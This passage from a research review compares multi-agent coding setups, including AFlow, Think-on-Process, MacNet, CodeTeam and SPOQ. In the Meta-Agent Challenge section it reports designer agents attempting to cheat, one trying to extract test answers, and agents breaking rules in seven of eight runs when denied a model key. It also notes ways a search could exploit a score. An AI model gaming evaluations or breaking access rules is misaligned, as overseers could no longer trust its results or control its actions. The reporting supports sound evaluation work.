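A separate reviewer starts without the writer's reasoning in its conversation, so it might be less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. In AutoGen, a separate Safeguard agent improved detection of unsafe code, mostly with GPT-3.5. With 2026 models, the clearest result is that more checking helps, whether the writer or a separate reviewer does it.

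In some of Lyu and colleagues' tasks, the agent could run a working copy of the program it had to rebuild and compare it with its own version. On a hard task involving a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped working with 47% of the hidden tests passing. With subagents, it reached 77%. The researchers then gave the single agent a short instruction to try all the original program's features first and, before finishing, check that its own version behaved the same way. With this instruction, the single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost.

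The newer GPT-6.1 Sol needed less prompting. Working alone, it kept checking for longer and passed 88% of the tests on the same task, and subagents added only two percentage points. This experiment doesn't isolate the value of a reviewer with a fresh view, because the subagents also wrote code. It also relied on a working program to compare against, which developers rarely have when they build something new. On tasks with only a written specification, the gain from subagents wasn't concentrated on the hard ones, perhaps because they had nothing reliable to check their work against.

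## Who should write the procedure?

MetaGPT's and ChatDev's developers each wrote a procedure in advance and used it for every project. A developer can also leave some or all of that job to software:

| Who arranges the work | When the order becomes fixed | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Before the first task | Knowledge of how such projects should go |
| A program that searches through arrangements of parts supplied by a person | After a search on sample tasks | Sample tasks and a way to score the results |
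| A trained controller | Step by step during each task | Many scored practice runs |
| The model doing the work | Step by step during each task | A model that plans and delegates well |

### AFlow: searching for a workflow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) treats the design of a procedure as a search problem. A workflow here is a short Python program that calls a language model one or more times. People supply the building blocks, such as generating an answer, reviewing and revising it, running tests, or choosing among several answers. The search decides which blocks to use, in what order and with which prompts. If $G$ is the score of workflow $W$ on task $T$, the aim is to find

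$$W^* = \arg\max_W G(W, T)$$

AFlow uses 20% of the problems for the search and keeps the rest for the final test. It first runs a blank workflow five times and keeps the search problems whose scores vary most. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a workflow.** AFlow picks from the best workflows so far and the blank one, usually favoring high scores.
2. **Alter it.** Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, reads logs of the workflow's answers and a record of earlier changes. It then makes one change to the prompts or the code.
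3. **Test it.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search problems and averages the scores.
4. **Record the result.** It stores the score, the change and whether the change helped, so that later rounds can build on successes and avoid repeating failures.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop improving. With $n$ candidates, the chance of choosing workflow $i$ in the first step is

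$$P(i) = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $s_{\max}$ is the best score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. For three workflows that score 80%, 78% and 70%, with scores entered as percentages, the chances are about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest candidate keeps a small chance because a poor workflow can sometimes lead to a good one.

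On school math problems, one round of the search added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. On MBPP, the search produced a procedure that included writing and running tests, which human designers had already found useful.

The table compares AFlow with the best of six hand-designed methods on each test, all using GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Plain model | Best hand-designed method | AFlow |
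|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

AFlow scored highest on every test, but the hand-designed methods it was compared with were general prompting techniques, such as asking for five answers and taking the most common one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with MetaGPT or ChatDev. Its gains may also be smaller than they reported. In the OneFlow paper's tests, AFlow beat the plain model by about one point on HumanEval and six on MBPP, compared with eight and 12 in the AFlow paper.

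AFlow needs sample problems and a numerical score. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended settings. A developer who changes models may have to search again. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 90.8 with a workflow that AFlow had found for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 94.7 with the one found for GPT-4o mini itself.

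For whole programs, the search would be much more expensive. Suppose a developer used 50 sample requests to look for a better version of ChatDev's chain. Running each request five times per round for 20 rounds would mean building 5,000 programs. At ChatDev's 2023 averages of seven minutes and 30 cents per program, that would take about 580 hours of running time and $1,500. Someone would also have to write tests for all 50 requests.

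### A new process for each ChatDev task

Think-on-Process, by Lin and colleagues, generates a separate process for each request. A model is given the request, a description of 14 possible phases and some example processes. It then writes a sequence of phases, such as design, coding and testing. ChatDev follows that sequence, and a compiler check determines whether the attempt succeeded.

At first, many of the sequences were poor, with phases in the wrong order or invented phases such as "UsernameSet". The researchers generated 1,000 sequences, 350 of them distinct, and kept those that succeeded at least 30% of the time. They also reran sequences that had failed often or had few trials, because one compiler result is weak evidence of whether a process is good. An algorithm then merged the successful sequences into a flow chart, and a description of that chart went into the prompt for future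 requests.

With GPT-3.5, the description raised the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points across five kinds of software. The rate rose from 30% to 67% for games and from 18% to 46% for educational programs. With GPT-4, the rate was at most 56% in every category before the change and at least 78% after it.

These gains were measured against the same model generating a process without the flow chart, not against ChatDev's fixed chain. In ChatDev's own test, which used GPT-3.5 and requests covering the same five areas, 88% of the fixed chain's programs ran. The two papers may have counted success differently, but their figures provide no evidence that a custom process did better than the fixed one.

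### Agent networks and a trained controller

ChatDev's developers then moved from a chain to a network, MacNet, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). According to *G-Memory* (2025), which includes its own version of MacNet, the network has no central agent. Instead, an extra agent on each link reads one agent's output and tells the next agent what to do, somewhat like the instructor in ChatDev's conversations.

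MacNet supported more than 1,000 agents, and irregular networks did better than regular ones. As the network grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Once performance levels off, extra agents add cost but little quality.

*AgentsNet* (2025) found the opposite trend. As networks of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents grew from 20 to 100, their performance fell steadily to near zero. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, though a large software team needs to do both kinds. MacNet's agents refined one another's work, while AgentsNet's had to coordinate across the whole network, for example to elect a leader.

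The same group's *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) puts a trained controller in charge, which it compares to a puppeteer. At each step $t$, the controller $\pi$ selects one agent $a_t$ from the current state of the team $S_t$ and the task $\tau$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t, \tau)$$

AutoGen's group-chat manager does a similar job with a prompt, while the puppeteer is trained on earlier runs through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the team's final result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that a second learned component estimates how much each choice contributed to that result.

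Training changes only the controller, so the skills of the available agents limit the gains. If no agent can repair a database, choosing agents in a better order won't help. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) adds that a central controller can become a single point of failure as a team grows. Like AFlow, the puppeteer also depends on a reliable score. Rewarding programs just for starting would train the controller to produce programs that start but may not work.

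### Can a model design the whole agent?

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more freedom than AFlow does. Each model had 12 or 24 hours to write an agent program, test it on sample tasks and improve it. The finished agent had to solve new tasks in math, science, competitive programming, software repair or command-line work. It had to run on a fixed model, either Qwen3 8B or Claude Haiku 4.5, so a strong designing model could not do the tasks itself.

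The researchers tested 39 combinations of designer and task, three times each. Only five beat the average of the human-built agents:

| Designer | Test | Model-designed agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AIME | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Terminal-Bench | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AIME | 74.4% | 73.3% |
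| Claude Opus 4.6 | LiveCodeBench | 55.7% | 55.5% |

The last three margins are smaller than the variation between runs. Opus 4.7's result is more convincing because all three of its agents beat every run of the human-built agent. On the math, science and competitive programming tests, the human-built baseline seems to have been a minimal agent with standard prompts, so the other failures are more striking.

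Results varied widely between attempts. Sonnet 4.6 designed science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. A developer relying on automatic design would therefore need several attempts and a separate test to choose between them. Newer models may be more dependable. The average score on SWE-bench rose from 44.3% with Opus 4.6 to 60.9% with Opus 4.7, close to the best human-built agent's 63.7%.

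The best designs were simple. For math and science, they generated several answers in parallel and chose one by vote. For software, they used one agent in a loop with a few tools and a reminder to check every requirement before stopping. None of the top agents on the math, science and competitive programming tests divided the work between a planner and workers.

An automatic auditor flagged five runs for attempted cheating, including one in which GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract the correct answers. None of these attempts raised a test score, because the researchers kept the test answers in a separate container and enforced limits on access. In another experiment, they withheld the key that agents needed to call a model, and the agents then broke the rules in seven of eight runs.

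Automatic design therefore needs a score that the designer cannot access or exploit. AFlow has a milder version of this problem, because the model that alters its workflows can read the expected answers to the search problems and could write hints about them into a prompt. AFlow's separate test problems should reveal such hints. A badly chosen score is harder to guard against. For example, a search that maximized ChatDev's quality score could raise it by deleting placeholder comments from unfinished code.

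### What current coding agents keep

Most current coding agents let the model doing the work decide what to do next, but they share several ideas with MetaGPT and ChatDev. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the source code of 11 systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. None of the 11 imports AutoGen or another general agent framework. The similarities in the table don't show that developers of current agents borrowed from the 2023 systems.

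| Idea in the 2023 systems | Similar feature in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written requirements and rules | Project instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which several systems load automatically |
| A design before the code | Gemini CLI's plan mode, in which the agent can only read until the user approves its plan |
| Agents that see only part of the history | Codex helpers that can start with only the last few turns, without earlier tool calls or reasoning |
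| A shared message pool | A database in Hermes, an open-source system, where a group of agents posts structured comments |
| A separate tester | Claude Code's built-in agent for running tests |

Nine of the 11 systems can start helper agents, though one needs an extension to do so. The helpers' roles tend to describe part of the task, such as exploring files, planning or testing, rather than a job in a company. Code also limits what many of the helpers can do. In OpenCode, for instance, the exploring agent can read files but not edit them.

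Users can still restrict how freely the model delegates. Codex has settings that forbid delegation, allow it only on request or let the model start helpers on its own. Claude Code still offers a fixed procedure in its optional coordinator mode, which runs research, synthesis, implementation and verification in that order.

The study describes how developers build these systems, not how well each feature works. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and no helper agents, yet its reported bug-fixing scores are in the same range as those of much larger systems. Some of the larger systems' extra features may therefore contribute more to safety or convenience than to task success.

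### Fixed procedures on a 2026 model

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its own versions of ChatDev's and MetaGPT's workflows on Qwen3.8-27B, a model released in August 2026. Each workflow made five attempts to build each of 104 Python libraries from written specifications, and hidden tests from the real projects checked the results.

In CodeTeam, several architect agents propose designs, and a CTO agent picks one and turns it into a contract. For each file, the contract specifies which agent writes it, which of its functions other files can call and which files it depends on. A program can check these details. Developer agents then write the files, and a QA agent runs tests and sends back errors.

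| Workflow | How it organizes the work | Hidden tests passed | Median computing time (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | One pass | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| AutoGPT | One agent plans as it goes | 38.9% | 10.5 |
| ChatDev | Fixed conversations | 39.5% | 7.2 |
| MetaGPT | Fixed roles and documents | 40.7% | 8.5 |
| CodeS | Fixed sketches of the project and its files, then code | 43.3% | 7.0 |
| Coordinator and workers | A coordinator hands out tasks | 46.6% | 27.5 |
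| CodeTeam | Fixed stages with a contract | 48.2% | 30.0 |

The three older fixed procedures scored slightly higher than AutoGPT and used less computing time. This is some evidence for planning the order of steps in advance, although AutoGPT is also a 2023 design and much simpler than a current coding agent. No workflow passed all the tests on any of its 520 attempts.

Extra computing explains much of CodeTeam's lead. A single agent given about the same computing time as CodeTeam passed 45.8% of the tests, which is 2.4 points below CodeTeam but above MetaGPT and ChatDev with their usual budgets. CodeTeam's lead over the coordinator was not statistically significant.

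Wang and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time on 24 of the libraries:

| Change to CodeTeam | Effect on hidden tests passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No testing and repair | −7.2 |
| A direct plan instead of the contract | −5.3 |
| No updates to interface descriptions during coding | −3.4 |
| One architect instead of four | −1.2 |
| A fixed number of developers | −0.1 |

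Only removing testing and repair caused a statistically significant loss. The effect of removing the contract fell just short of significance ($p = 0.055$), though in a separate test removing it clearly made the projects' structure less like that of the originals. The number of architects or developers mattered much less than the checks on their work.

Even the QA agent's approval was only a rough guide to whether a program worked. Programs it accepted passed an average of 55% of the hidden tests, compared with 40% for those it rejected.

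### Checking the plan before the code

*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) adds a check before coding begins. A person and a model divide a project into tasks of one to four hours and list which tasks depend on others. A program then groups the tasks into waves, so that agents can work in parallel on tasks whose prerequisites are complete.

A model scores the plan on ten measures, such as whether the tasks cover all the goals. The average must be at least 95 out of 100, with no score below 90. Finished code goes through a similar check. A human can revise the plan, and agents can ask for help while they work.

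On four software projects, checking only the code raised the share of tests passed from 91.25% to 95%, and checking both the plan and the code raised it to 99.75%. In another experiment on the same projects, human review of the plan raised the pass rate from 96.5% to 99.75% and reduced defects per task from 0.47 to 0.03.

These figures are weak evidence. In the second experiment, the version without human review had 0.47 defects per task, while in the first, the version with no checks had only 0.34. Either the setups differed or the scoring was inconsistent, and four projects are too few to tell which. SPOQ's developers also ran the tests themselves.

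### When a fixed procedure still makes sense

The cost of designing a procedure matters less when many tasks share it. A $44 AFlow search produces a fixed procedure and, spread over 10,000 questions, adds less than half a cent to each. AFlow's gains on unseen problems support this approach for short tasks with a clear score. Extending it to whole software projects is a matter of judgment.

CodeTeam's experiments support using a shared contract and compulsory tests when several agents write connected files. This evidence favors setting the interfaces and checks in advance, but gives little reason to do the same for the number of agents or their job titles.

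A fixed planning method may help a small, weak model more than a strong one. In SPOQ's planning test, the method raised the share of requirements covered from 56% to 91% with an open Qwen model, and from 93% to almost 100% with Claude. This difference is plausible, but the test used only four projects, and the Qwen figures come from single runs.

**Required records.** Some organizations must be able to show who changed a program, when and why. SPOQ has agents write a journal entry after each work session that lists the changed files, test results and problems. A fixed rule produces such records more reliably than letting the model decide when to write them. SPOQ's experiments did not test the journal separately, so whether it leads to better software is a matter of judgment.

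**Mandatory approvals.** If a person must approve a release, code should enforce that step, just as code checks that moves are legal in AutoGen's chess game. Codex lets developers write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. The reason to enforce approvals in code follows from how the software works. That approvals improve the result is mostly a judgment, with limited support from SPOQ's small test.

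The model can still plan the work between approvals. Bhati argues that human review becomes the bottleneck when an agent can produce ten plausible changes an hour. This is another reason to prefer a few well-placed approvals to many hurried ones.
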